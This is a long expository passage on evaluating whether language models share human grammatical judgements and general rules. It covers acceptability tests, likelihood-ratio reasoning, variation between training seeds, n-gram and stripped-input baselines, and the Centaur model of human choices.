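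The way that model produces its scores may be part of the reason. Each score is the model's confidence in its verdict, with a plus sign for "acceptable" and a minus sign for "unacceptable". With only two possible verdicts, the confidence is never below one half, so no score falls near zero and no sentence can be scored as borderline. It is also hard to judge how bad 38% is without knowing how often one group of people would meet the criterion when compared with another.

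Newer models do well on many of the same sentences. Liu and Reiter (2026), in *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, tested five models on 1,184 sentence pairs based on *Linguistic Inquiry*, asking about each pair 50 times. People's accuracy centred on about 93%, and most of the models scored higher.

Liu and Reiter also sorted the pairs into broad types of grammatical contrast and compared the models' accuracy on each type with people's. Besides correlation, they used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which one set of accuracy rates would have to shift to turn it into the other. Llama 4 Maverick was closest to people on both measures, but the two measures ranked the other models differently. With the original prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a fairly high correlation with people (0.79) but the largest distance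 from them (0.042). GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest correlation (0.63) but the second-smallest distance (0.021).

A small distance can be misleading because the measure ignores which accuracy rate belongs to which type. A model could have a distance of zero and still struggle with the contrasts that people find easy. There was some sign of this mismatch, as the models did worst on binding (the rules for words such as "herself" and "him"), while people did worst on ellipsis (where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can supply).

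### A dispute over eighty sentences

The best-known disagreement about such comparisons began with Dentella, Günther and Leivada's 2023 paper, *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They tested eight grammatical phenomena, using five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. Between November 2022 and February 2023, they asked two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and ChatGPT, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They asked this ten times per sentence, which gave 800 answers per model.

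The models were right 57% of the time. They answered "yes" to 75% of the questions, although only half of the sentences were grammatical, and none of the three did better than chance on the ungrammatical ones. Their answers were also unstable. On average, a model gave its less common answer to a sentence almost twice in ten attempts. Eighty English speakers, who judged the same sentences by pressing one key for correct and another for incorrect, did much better. Dentella and colleagues concluded that there was no good reason to adopt these models as theories of human language.

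Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a second one that differed only in the relevant grammar, and compared the probabilities that davinci2 and davinci3 gave the two. Both models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another.

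They also compared these results with the answers that Dentella and colleagues had collected from people. The less surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, the more often people had accepted it, with a correlation of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because half of the sentences were grammatical and people accepted those much more often than the rest. A model that chose correctly in every pair, but by random margins, would also show a substantial correlation. The correlations don't measure how well the models predict which of two *grammatical* sentences people accept more often.

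Finally, Hu and colleagues gave the models the exact instructions that people had seen. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in davinci3 but not in davinci2, and both still scored near chance. The newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 beat the human participants.

Leivada and colleagues answered in the short reply discussed earlier, which called for a probability threshold, and at greater length in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (2024). Even the best threshold sorted only 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about the same accuracy as the models' answers to questions. They also suggest that the models may favour the sentences people accept only because such sentences are more common in the training data. They argue that a match on one task does not show that a model works as people do.

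Leivada and colleagues also criticise how Hu and colleagues handled odd replies. The models were supposed to answer "C" for correct or "N" for incorrect. Hu and colleagues counted the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a "C" and excluded another that contained neither letter. Leivada and colleagues counted all such replies as wrong and found that people were more accurate than davinci2 and davinci3. This hardly changes the conclusion, since Hu and colleagues had already reported that both models were near chance, and only 4% of the replies contained no usable letter. The good results of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 are harder to dismiss. Leivada and colleagues suggest that these models might have seen the sentences, which were online by then, but they had no direct evidence.

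Most of these findings are compatible. Dentella and colleagues found that three models from 2022 and 2023 could not reliably judge these sentences when asked. Hu and colleagues found that two of the same models nevertheless gave grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones when the two were closely matched. Dentella and colleagues had no evidence against this, and they say they never claimed that models cannot form grammatical generalisations.

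The claim that models have "human-like" grammatical abilities is harder to support because, as Leivada and colleagues point out, a model that beats people is not behaving like them. Hu and colleagues' reply does show that the failures in the original test depended partly on the models and the wording. In a later paper, *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024) accept that size matters but maintain that larger models still do not understand language as well as people.

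### When speakers and the rule part

Human accuracy on centre embedding was 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing. "The book that the student who the exam had exhausted borrowed was overdue" is grammatical but hard to follow. Without "borrowed", "the student" has no verb, yet many readers don't notice. Dentella and colleagues used the grammatical rule to decide which answers were correct, and attribute people's mistakes to limits on memory and attention. The rule seems the right standard for testing whether a model has learned it, because anyone can check a sentence by looking for a verb to go with each subject. A model of human reading should share people's mistakes, and low scores for both don't show that it does, since they could be failing on different sentences.

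In the sentences about anaphora, a word such as "themselves" refers back to someone. Dentella and colleagues marked sentences that used "themselves" for one person as ungrammatical. Some participants agreed, while others accepted every sentence. Hu and colleagues argue that those who accepted them speak a variety of English that allows this use, as in "Somebody hurt themselves", so they were not making mistakes. Similarly, people accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" 43% of the time, although the answer key marked them wrong.

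The human evidence is limited because each of the 80 participants judged only one phenomenon, and the two groups on anaphora come from just ten people. If the split is real, averaging would hide it. When half of the speakers always accept a construction and the other half never do, the average acceptance rate is 50%, the same as if everyone were unsure. A model that matched this average would not resemble any actual speaker, so it would make more sense to test whether the model follows one group's rule consistently.

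Researchers disagree about whether to evaluate models against grammatical rules or people's judgements. Dentella and colleagues favour the rules because they think acceptability depends on a body and a social life, which models lack. Vázquez Martínez favours people's judgements because linguists derive the rules from those judgements and may revise the rules.

In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish "human-level" systems, which are as accurate as people, from "human-like" ones, which also share people's errors, doubts and disagreements. They gave 117 people questions from nine tests of social and common-sense reasoning, and found that people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average. One test labelled the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people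 gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing models with the full range of human answers when the correct answer depends only on what people think. They note that copying human errors in mathematics could do harm. Grammar falls between these cases, because its rules depend on what speakers accept but also apply to sentences that speakers find too hard to follow.

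### The same verdict for different reasons

People accept "Lions have manes" but not "Lions are male", even though more lions are male than have manes. These sentences are generics, which make a claim about a whole kind. They are useful for comparing models with people because psychologists have studied what makes people accept them.

Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, compared twelve models with existing human ratings of 84 generics. The ratings came from an earlier study, which explained them using two factors. Prevalence (P) is how common people think a property is within the kind, from 0 to 100. Cue validity (C) is how strongly the property points to that kind rather than to similar ones, from −3 to +3. For generics that describe a feature, this formula predicted acceptability (A), also on a scale from −3 to +3:

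A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

The last term means that prevalence matters less when the property is distinctive. If C is −1, increasing prevalence from 10 to 90 raises the predicted rating by 4 points, from about −2.5 to 1.5. If C is 2.5, the same increase adds only 1.2 points. This is why people accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria" although few mosquitoes do.

Both factors also predicted the models' ratings. The interaction between them usually went in the same direction as in people, but it was rarely statistically significant for a single model. Noise may partly explain this, because each human rating was an average over many people, while each model gave a single whole number. When Abassy and colleagues used averaged estimates of prevalence and cue validity, the human pattern became clearer.

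A third factor, whether the model judged the sentence to be factually accurate, had the largest weight in almost every model. Striking or dangerous properties did not raise the models' ratings, although some psychologists think people accept sentences about such properties on little evidence. In six of the smaller models, Abassy and colleagues changed the internal representation of a sentence in the direction associated with factual accuracy, and the acceptability rating rose, so this factor does seem to influence the models' judgements.

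It is less certain that people differ from models in this respect. A separate 2026 study found that danger affected people's judgements only when a property was neither very rare nor very common. Abassy and colleagues know of no human ratings of factual accuracy for these sentences, so accuracy may matter just as much to people.

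## The inference from a match to a general rule

Researchers who find that a model shares people's preferences usually want to conclude that it has learned the rule. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If the model had learned the general rule, it would prefer the sentences that people prefer.
2. It does prefer those sentences.
3. So it has probably learned the general rule.

Inferring a general rule from a match is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, unless the conclusion includes the word "probably". Rain makes a street wet, but a wet street does not prove that it has rained, because someone may have washed it. In the same way, a model that makes each verb agree with the nearest noun will share people's preferences in most English sentences without having learned the general rule. The argument with "probably" works only if a match is less likely under the other explanations than under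 the general rule.

### What a match does to the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a match should change someone's mind:

odds after the match = odds before it × P(match | general rule) / P(match | other explanation)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a model with the head-noun rule prefers the same verb as people 90% of the time, since other influences sometimes interfere. (The percentages here are invented.) On sentences like "The keys are on the table", a model with the nearest-noun rule would also match people 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds stay the same no matter how many such sentences we test.

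On "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the nearest-noun model would match people only 10% of the time. The ratio is now 9, and three independent matches multiply the odds by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. Someone who initially favoured the nearest-noun rule over the head-noun rule by 10 to 1 should now favour the head-noun rule by about 73 to 1.

But there may be a third explanation. The model may have memorised common phrases, such as "the keys to the … are", without any rule that covers other nouns. If the test uses familiar phrases, this might predict a match 85% of the time. Three matches then multiply the odds in favour of the head-noun rule by only (0.90/0.85)³, or about 1.2. Here are all three explanations, starting with equal probabilities:

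| Explanation | Chance of one match | Chance of three matches | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-noun rule | 90% | 72.9% | 33.3% | 54.2% |
| Nearest-noun rule | 10% | 0.1% | 33.3% | 0.1% |
| Memorised phrases | 85% | 61.4% | 33.3% | 45.7% |

A researcher who had considered only the first two would be 99.9% sure of the head-noun rule.

More sentences of the same kind would separate the head-noun rule from memorised phrases very slowly. A model with the head-noun rule fails to match people one time in ten, and each failure counts slightly against the rule. With these failures included, it would take about 200 independent sentences, on average, to favour the head-noun rule over memorised phrases by a factor of 9, which a single match achieves against the nearest-noun rule. Finding sentences on which the explanations disagree is usually more efficient. Invented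 words can do this, including in word formation, where a general rule and an analogy with familiar words often give the same answer. Filtering the training data can weaken another explanation, that the model has seen the construction before.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the sentences are independent, meaning that once we know which explanation is true, the result on one sentence doesn't help us predict the result on the next. Sentences from one template rarely meet this condition. A model that makes the verb agree with the first noun will get "The keys to the cabinet are", "The keys to the cupboard are" and every similar sentence right for the same reason. If a model always gets either all the sentences from a template right or all of them wrong, a thousand correct results multiply the odds by 9, just as one would. The 67,000 pairs in BLiMP therefore provide much less evidence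 about general rules than 67,000 independent pairs would.

### Equal scores, different rules

Models do not always learn the same rule, so it matters that a familiar test cannot separate two rules. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained small networks to turn statements into questions. One possible rule is to move the main verb's auxiliary (a helping verb such as "do") to the front, and another is to move the first auxiliary. "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" becomes "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" under the main-verb rule and "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" under the first-auxiliary rule. The training data contained no questions for which the two rules give different results.

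The researchers trained each network design 100 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. One design typically got every familiar sentence right. On the new questions, its median run put the main verb's auxiliary first 64% of the time, but individual runs ranged from 17% to 90%.

They then tested the agreement rules from the start of this report. The networks had to put sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense, after training on examples that fitted both rules. The design that had often moved the right auxiliary now chose "swim", agreeing with "yaks", almost every time, as did every other design that processed sentences word by word. A preference for the structural rule in questions therefore gave no reason to expect the same preference in agreement.

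These networks could learn the head-noun rule. One design got only 4% of the new sentences right after training on ambiguous data, but 91% when the training data clearly supported the rule. The only network that learned the rule from ambiguous data was given a correct grammatical analysis of every sentence and had a structure built around that analysis. McCoy and colleagues suggested that human-like generalisation may require such a structure. Hobbs and McCoy later weakened this suggestion by showing that ordinary transformers also learned the rule from ambiguous data if the words appeared in predictable enough pairings.

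Runs can also diverge without deliberately ambiguous training data. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports 100 runs that each started from the same copy of BERT and trained it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small final layer. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

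The researchers then used pairs of sentences in which the second reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. A model that relied on shared words would get these wrong, and random guessing would get 50% right.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
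| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The results for sentences of one type also depend strongly on each other. In the first row, the standard deviation between runs was 17 percentage points. If every run had had the same independent 19% chance on each pair, the standard deviation on a 100-pair test would have been only about 4 points. A test with about 5 independent pairs would produce a spread of 17 points (0.19 × 0.81 / 0.17² ≈ 5). Testing a single run on thousands of such pairs is therefore no better for estimating how well this training method works on average than testing about five independent pairs.

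The good and bad runs seem to reach distinct solutions rather than slight variants of one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found them in separate basins of the loss landscape. A basin is a region of settings that all give low error, and moving between basins means passing through settings with higher error.

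D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, named this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. These models may behave differently on other kinds of data.

Underspecification differs from cases where a shortcut improves the score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks may have reflected information that was not in the picture, so ignoring them would have lowered the score, and any well-trained model should learn to use them. When a procedure is underspecified, a model with the intended rule would score just as well as the others, and which one the researcher gets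 depends on chance.

In one of their experiments, they trained five versions of BERT from scratch, then made 20 models from each by training it further to rate how similar two sentences are. For all 100 models, the correlation with people's ratings was between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each model rated sentences such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or "a man is walking", and compared the results with the share of women in each occupation. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so models that matched people about equally well differed a great deal in how much they associated occupations with gender.

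Recent studies have found similar splits in transformers. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. In the training data, the acceptable strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were properly nested, as in "(())", while the other strings had neither property. Every model scored at least 99% on familiar strings. The researchers then tried strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers but bad nesting. One group of models rejected nearly all of these strings, and another accepted nearly all.

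A third, smaller group of models relied only on the first bracket. That rule gives the wrong answer for half of the unacceptable strings in the familiar data, so these models must have used a different rule there. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-bracket rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, even a correct account of how a model handles familiar cases may not predict how it will handle unfamiliar ones.

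Larger models may vary less. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the final layers of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, using 80 different seeds, and retrained the models on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller models split into a group that scored close to zero and a group that scored at least 25%, the rate expected from guessing. The larger models consistently scored around or above that rate. The low-scoring models had not learned to answer in the required format, which is a basic skill.

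Some preferences are also more stable across training runs than others. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds gave to the same text. After diverging earlier in training, larger models became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. The models agreed more reliably on frequent words and function words (such as "the" and "is") than on rare words and content words. A choice between "is" and "are" should therefore vary less between runs than a choice between two rare verbs.

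Results on ordinary minimal pairs can be fairly consistent between training runs. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained models with three seeds and compared them on 34 phenomena in 96 configurations. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02 on a learning scale from 0 to 1, or about one percentage point of accuracy when models are well above chance. In a tenth of cases the gap was at least 0.16, or about eight points. Three seeds can easily miss a split between runs. If half of all runs learned a rule, three runs would all agree a quarter of the time. But a split that affected many of the 3,264 combinations of phenomenon and configuration would have shown up in the overall figures. Large differences between runs seem most likely when the training data fit two rules and the test uses cases where those rules disagree.

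This variation between runs matters for claims about what a type of network learns from a type of data, so testing such a claim requires several runs. Someone who wants to know about one particular model needs to test that model on unfamiliar cases, and other runs are irrelevant.

### Two clocks

Some researchers go further and infer from a match that the model works in the same way as the human mind or brain. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, criticise this inference in cognitive computational neuroscience, a field that uses neural networks as models of the brain. They find that researchers often argue as if a correlation with human behaviour or brain activity implied that a model does what people do. Guest and Martin think the implication runs the other way, so if a model does what people do, its behaviour should correlate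 with theirs.

They also point out that researchers treat matches and failures inconsistently. Small changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a network classify a panda as a gibbon. If a match implied that networks and people work the same way, such a failure should count heavily against the match. Researchers usually conclude instead that the network needs adjustment.

Guest and Martin illustrate the problem with two clocks that look identical from the outside, one mechanical and one digital. Both show the time, but you can't learn how one works by opening the other. Philosophers call it multiple realisability when very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The mechanical clock needs winding, but it would be a mistake to infer that the digital one does too because both show the time.

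*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found something similar even among versions of Pythia-14M, a very small language model, that differed only in their random seeds. All of them learned to use context to interpret ambiguous words, and they improved in much the same way during training. But the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that mattered most for this were in different layers in different versions.

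Guest and Martin say that they don't recommend deductive rules for inductive problems, but they argue that scientists who reason with probabilities also go wrong if they get the relationship between model and data the wrong way round. The likelihood argument avoids this mistake because it starts from a mechanism and works out how probable the behaviour would be. But another of their points still applies to it, which is that inference to the best explanation works only if the list of explanations includes a good one, because otherwise the comparison only identifies the least bad.

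Behaviour can still rule out mechanisms. A model that reliably prefers "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" is not just following the nearest-noun rule, which would favour "is". Guest and Martin's own version of the implication supports this reasoning, since a mechanism that predicts a behaviour becomes less plausible if the behaviour doesn't occur.

Their criticism also has less force against the claim that a model has learned a general rule, because two systems can work differently and still both give correct answers in new cases. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model's method cannot be general if it differs from the human one. They give the example of a network that learns a general method of addition unlike the one people use. Unlike a table of memorised sums, the network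 can handle new numbers.

A system's mechanism affects when it fails. A mechanical clock stops if nobody winds it, and a digital one stops when its battery runs out. Watching them for an hour would not reveal either weakness.

### What a mismatch shows

Excluding a rule because a model failed a test assumes that a model with the rule would have passed. That assumption can be wrong. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. This may be because they can't control their hands well. When psychologists showed babies objects that seemed to float without support, the babies stared for longer, as if surprised.

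Sometimes the failure remains after researchers remove the obstacle. Chimpanzees cannot produce the sounds of English, so one project raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never learned its grammar. Firestone considers this failure much better evidence of a missing ability than a failure to speak would have been. He recommends similar care when comparing machines with people, which can mean giving machines human limitations, giving people the machine's limitations, or adapting the task to each.

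With language models, the question itself may hide an ability. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. As in Hu and Levy's study, reading the probabilities directly generally gave higher accuracy than asking questions, and this advantage was larger for smaller models. For grammar, the evidence that size mattered was fairly weak (p = 0.046), and in two of the five model families the gap hardly changed with size. In a separate test of word prediction, the direct method also revealed one model's ability earlier in its training. An ability that seems to appear suddenly as models grow may therefore already have been present in smaller models, but hidden by the difficulty of the test.

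But Ide and colleagues' results show that the direct method is not always the easier test, so researchers have to find out which method hinders which model.

Obstacles like these can make right answers weaker evidence, as well as wrong ones, because they bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1. In the earlier example, a preference for "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" would divide the odds in favour of the head-noun rule by 9. Now suppose that the researcher asks the model a question, and that half the time the model misunderstands it and guesses. A model with the head-noun rule would then answer wrongly 30% of the time, and one with the nearest-noun rule 70% of the time. A wrong answer would divide the odds by only 2.3, and a right answer would multiply them by the same amount.

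Millière and Rathkopf describe two further obstacles, one of which is a lack of computation. They discuss an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before answering. It had to work out what was too big in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps and then needed larger jars. After a few repetitions, the model gave "jars" a higher probability than "glow sticks". After more repetitions, and with no further training, it gave "glow sticks" the higher probability.

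The other obstacle is interference between mechanisms. When researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2), it developed a general method while it still had memorised answers to particular sums. The memorised answers lowered its accuracy on new sums until later training removed them. A model can therefore have both a general rule and a shortcut, and a single preference does not show which the model will use next.

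Researchers can disagree about what counts as an obstacle. Some models solve puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" but do worse when the alphabet is in a new order. Critics took this as evidence that the models cannot reason by analogy in general. The researchers who had reported the success replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting, which models did badly without the help of a computer program. Millière and Rathkopf agree with this reply. But anyone who thinks that reasoning by analogy includes keeping track of positions in an unfamiliar sequence will count the worse results as a failure of that reasoning.

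The 2022 experiment on nested agreement raises a similar question. Models did much worse than people, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen later gave models a few examples in their prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had seen. The examples may have shown the models what the task was or helped them work out the rule on the spot, and practice may have done either for the people.

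If a defender blames a model's failure on the test, it is reasonable to ask them to name the obstacle and show that removing it restores the right preference. Otherwise, they could excuse every failure this way. Critics can also apply a double standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that researchers often dismiss human errors as slips of performance but treat a model's errors as proof that it lacks the ability. Dentella and colleagues, for example, attribute people's poor results on centre embedding to limits on memory and attention.

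## Checking whether a simpler model or a stripped input scores as well

Testing another explanation for a model's preferences is often quicker than arguing about it. One control runs the same test on a baseline too simple to represent the rule being tested, such as a program that counts short word sequences. Another keeps the model but removes from its input information that the task requires. If the score barely changes in either case, the test did not require the rule.

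### Counting short word sequences

An n-gram model predicts each word from the few words before it, based on how often they occurred together in a body of text. A bigram model uses one previous word, a trigram model two and a 5-gram model four. These models don't represent subjects or clauses. After "The keys to the cabinet", a 5-gram model can learn to prefer "are" only if its text contained "keys to the cabinet are" or something very close. Otherwise it falls back on shorter sequences, and "cabinet is" is more common than "cabinet are".

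Such models can still look impressive. In 2005 the psychologists Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen trained a bigram model on transcripts of mothers talking to small children. They tested it on questions like the one about the crying boy, which linguists had used to argue that children are born with some knowledge of grammar. The model chose the grammatical version of nearly every pair. Most word pairs are the same in both versions, so their probabilities cancel, leaving this comparison:

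| Version | Word pairs that decide the choice |
|---|---|
| Is the little boy who is crying hurt? | "who is", "is crying", "crying hurt" |
| Is the little boy who crying is hurt? | "who crying", "crying is", "is hurt" |

"Who is" is common partly because it appears in simple questions such as "Who is that?" In 2008 Xuân-Nga Cao Kam and colleagues showed that the model's success depended largely on this accident of English. The model did much worse on questions like "Is the wagon that your sister is pushing red?", where it has to rely on "sister is" instead.

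In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) argue that simple models can also do well on modern tests built from templates. Warstadt and colleagues, who created one such test, BLiMP, had run a 5-gram model on it, trained on 3.1 billion words of news. The model scored about 60% overall and above chance on most of the twelve categories. On subject-verb agreement, it came close to the neural networks when the verb stood next to its subject, but fell far below chance when another noun came between them. Of the agreement sentences, therefore, only those with an intervening noun show that the networks had learned something beyond short sequences. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues estimate that about half of BLiMP's 67 contrasts are uninformative because a simple model can do well on them.

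They then trained n-gram models on speech to children and compared them with BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on the same speech. They used BLiMP and Zorro, a similar test with 23 contrasts and a simpler vocabulary. These are some of the BLiMP results for the 5-gram model, with an example of each contrast:

| Well-formed sentence | Its partner | 5-gram model | BabyBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna thinks that she won. | Anna thinks that herself won. | 100% | 44% |
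| Only Bill would ever complain. | Even Bill would ever complain. | 98% | 72% |
| Joel found the vase that Ann might take. | Joel found what Ann might take the vase. | 37% | 73% |
| A sketch of lights doesn't appear. | A sketch of lights don't appear. | 26% | 29% |

Averaged over all contrasts, the 5-gram model scored 63% on Zorro and 51% on BLiMP, while BabyBERTa scored 79% and 61%. A second 5-gram model used parts of speech instead of words. At least one of the two 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 contrasts and 23 of BLiMP's 67.

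This is less damaging to BabyBERTa than it sounds, because BabyBERTa was close to chance on many BLiMP contrasts. Even a model with arbitrary preferences would sometimes beat it on those, and the baseline had two attempts. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also counted how often at least one of the n-gram models chose correctly, which was 83% of the time on Zorro and 68% on BLiMP. They took these figures as a sign that the tests capture surface patterns, but two models choosing independently at random would reach 75% by that measure.

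Their other baseline was a set of handwritten rules. One rule accepts the sentence whose third-last word is "the", and another accepts the shorter sentence. The rules scored 94% on Zorro, with perfect scores on 14 contrasts, and 84% on BLiMP. These scores show how little the sentences within a contrast vary. However, the researchers could tailor each rule to the test, whereas training a model to predict words would not obviously make it rely on the third-last one. An n-gram model's success is more worrying because the model learns from ordinary text, as larger models do.

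### What a baseline can rule out

If a 5-gram model gets every pair of some contrast right, a large model's perfect score on that contrast is hardly evidence of a general rule. But the large model may not rely on short sequences as the 5-gram model does. BabyBERTa scored 44% on the sentences with "that herself", although it had learned from the same text as a 5-gram model that scored 100%, so it did not use the shortcut available in that text.

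A baseline's failure also rules out only the shortcuts that baseline could use. The 5-gram model's poor score on sentences like "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" shows that short word sequences are not enough to get them right. A model could still succeed by making the verb agree with the first noun, because the subject comes first in all the BLiMP agreement sentences. Only a baseline that used this rule would show that it works.

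These limits matter for an argument by Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman, who hold that we learn more from a model's success than from its failure. If a model has no advantage over a child and still learns some piece of grammar, the child could in principle learn it the same way. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that this argument requires a test that only a learner with the grammar could pass. A trigram model, however, did about as well as BabyBERTa on the LI-Adger sentences.

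They also measured how much scores varied within sets of eight sentences that had the same structure but different words. People's ratings varied by 0.29 standard deviations on average, and the neural models' scores by between 0.45 and 0.55. The trigram model, which nobody considers a serious account of human grammar, came closest to the human figure when scored by log-probability (0.33) but was furthest from it when scored by SLOR (0.60).

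### Hiding half of the question

In 2018 several research groups applied the other control, removing information, to natural language inference, the task of judging whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Nobody should be able to do this from the second sentence alone. But when Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the second sentences, it was right about 67% of the time on one well-known dataset and 53% on another, compared with about a third for guessing.

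The clues came from how people wrote the sentences. When asked to contradict a description of a photograph, many used words like "nobody" or "never", so those words became a sign of contradiction. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) mentions a similar clue in reading tests, where "All above choices are correct" is often the right answer. Models trained on those tests learned to choose it even when it was wrong.

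The 67% measures how well a classifier can predict the labels from clues in one sentence alone. It is a minimum, since a better classifier might find more clues. It doesn't show how a model given both sentences makes its predictions, because such a model may use the clues, the relationship between the sentences, or both.

Training a new model on the stripped text, as Gururangan and colleagues did, shows what information remains in it. Researchers can instead give the stripped text to a model already trained on the full version. That tests the model more directly, but a low score is harder to interpret, because it may result from the text being unlike anything in the model's training.

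### Centaur, a model of human choices

The largest recent dispute over stripped inputs concerns Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will do in psychological experiments. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues collected 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They rewrote each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened. In one experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and learn how many points they won or lost.

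The researchers started with Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small additional set, 0.15% as many, to predict the key presses. They then measured the average surprisal of people's actual choices, where lower is better. They compared the result with those of Llama without the extra training and of specialised cognitive models, which psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task.

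| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A model with a surprisal of 0.44 gives a typical choice a probability of about 64%, and one with a surprisal of 0.56 gives it about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments for which the researchers had such a model.

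The later rows of the table are stronger evidence of generalisation, because the training data contained no magic carpets, no choices between exactly three machines and no logical reasoning. The specialised model in the third row is rather easy to beat, though. The researchers had fitted it to a task with two machines, and its score of 0.98 is close to the 1.10 that random guessing would give. Centaur's training also included tasks with more than three machines. In six further kinds of experiment, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama, though in one the difference was not statistically significant.

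### Removing the task from Centaur's input

Liu and Ding tested Centaur on the four tasks it had predicted best. In one, people decide whether to plant trees in two gardens and have to learn which trees grow well in each. The researchers changed the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of each trial.
- They kept the record but replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time.
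- They removed everything except the choices.

Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed, and when it was given the misleading instruction. It beat them on two tasks when the input contained only the choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The first result is weak evidence for this, because the record of each trial reveals much of the task. It describes each tree's leaves and branches, the person's choice, and the points that planting the tree earned or would have earned. Someone who had never seen the instructions could work out most of them from this record. Liu and Ding added the misleading order to address this objection, reasoning that a model that followed it would always choose J. But Centaur has to predict what a participant will do next, and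 the record showed that participants did not always choose J, so a sensible person making the same prediction would also ignore the order.

The result with only the choices is harder to dismiss. Centaur was given no information about the trees or the points, yet on two tasks it predicted people better than models built for those tasks. Beating the specialised models therefore can't show that Centaur understands what people are doing. However, Liu and Ding seem wrong to expect that a model with real understanding would fall to about chance without the text. Someone who has pressed J nine times in a row will probably press it again, and a model that understood the task perfectly could still use that fact.

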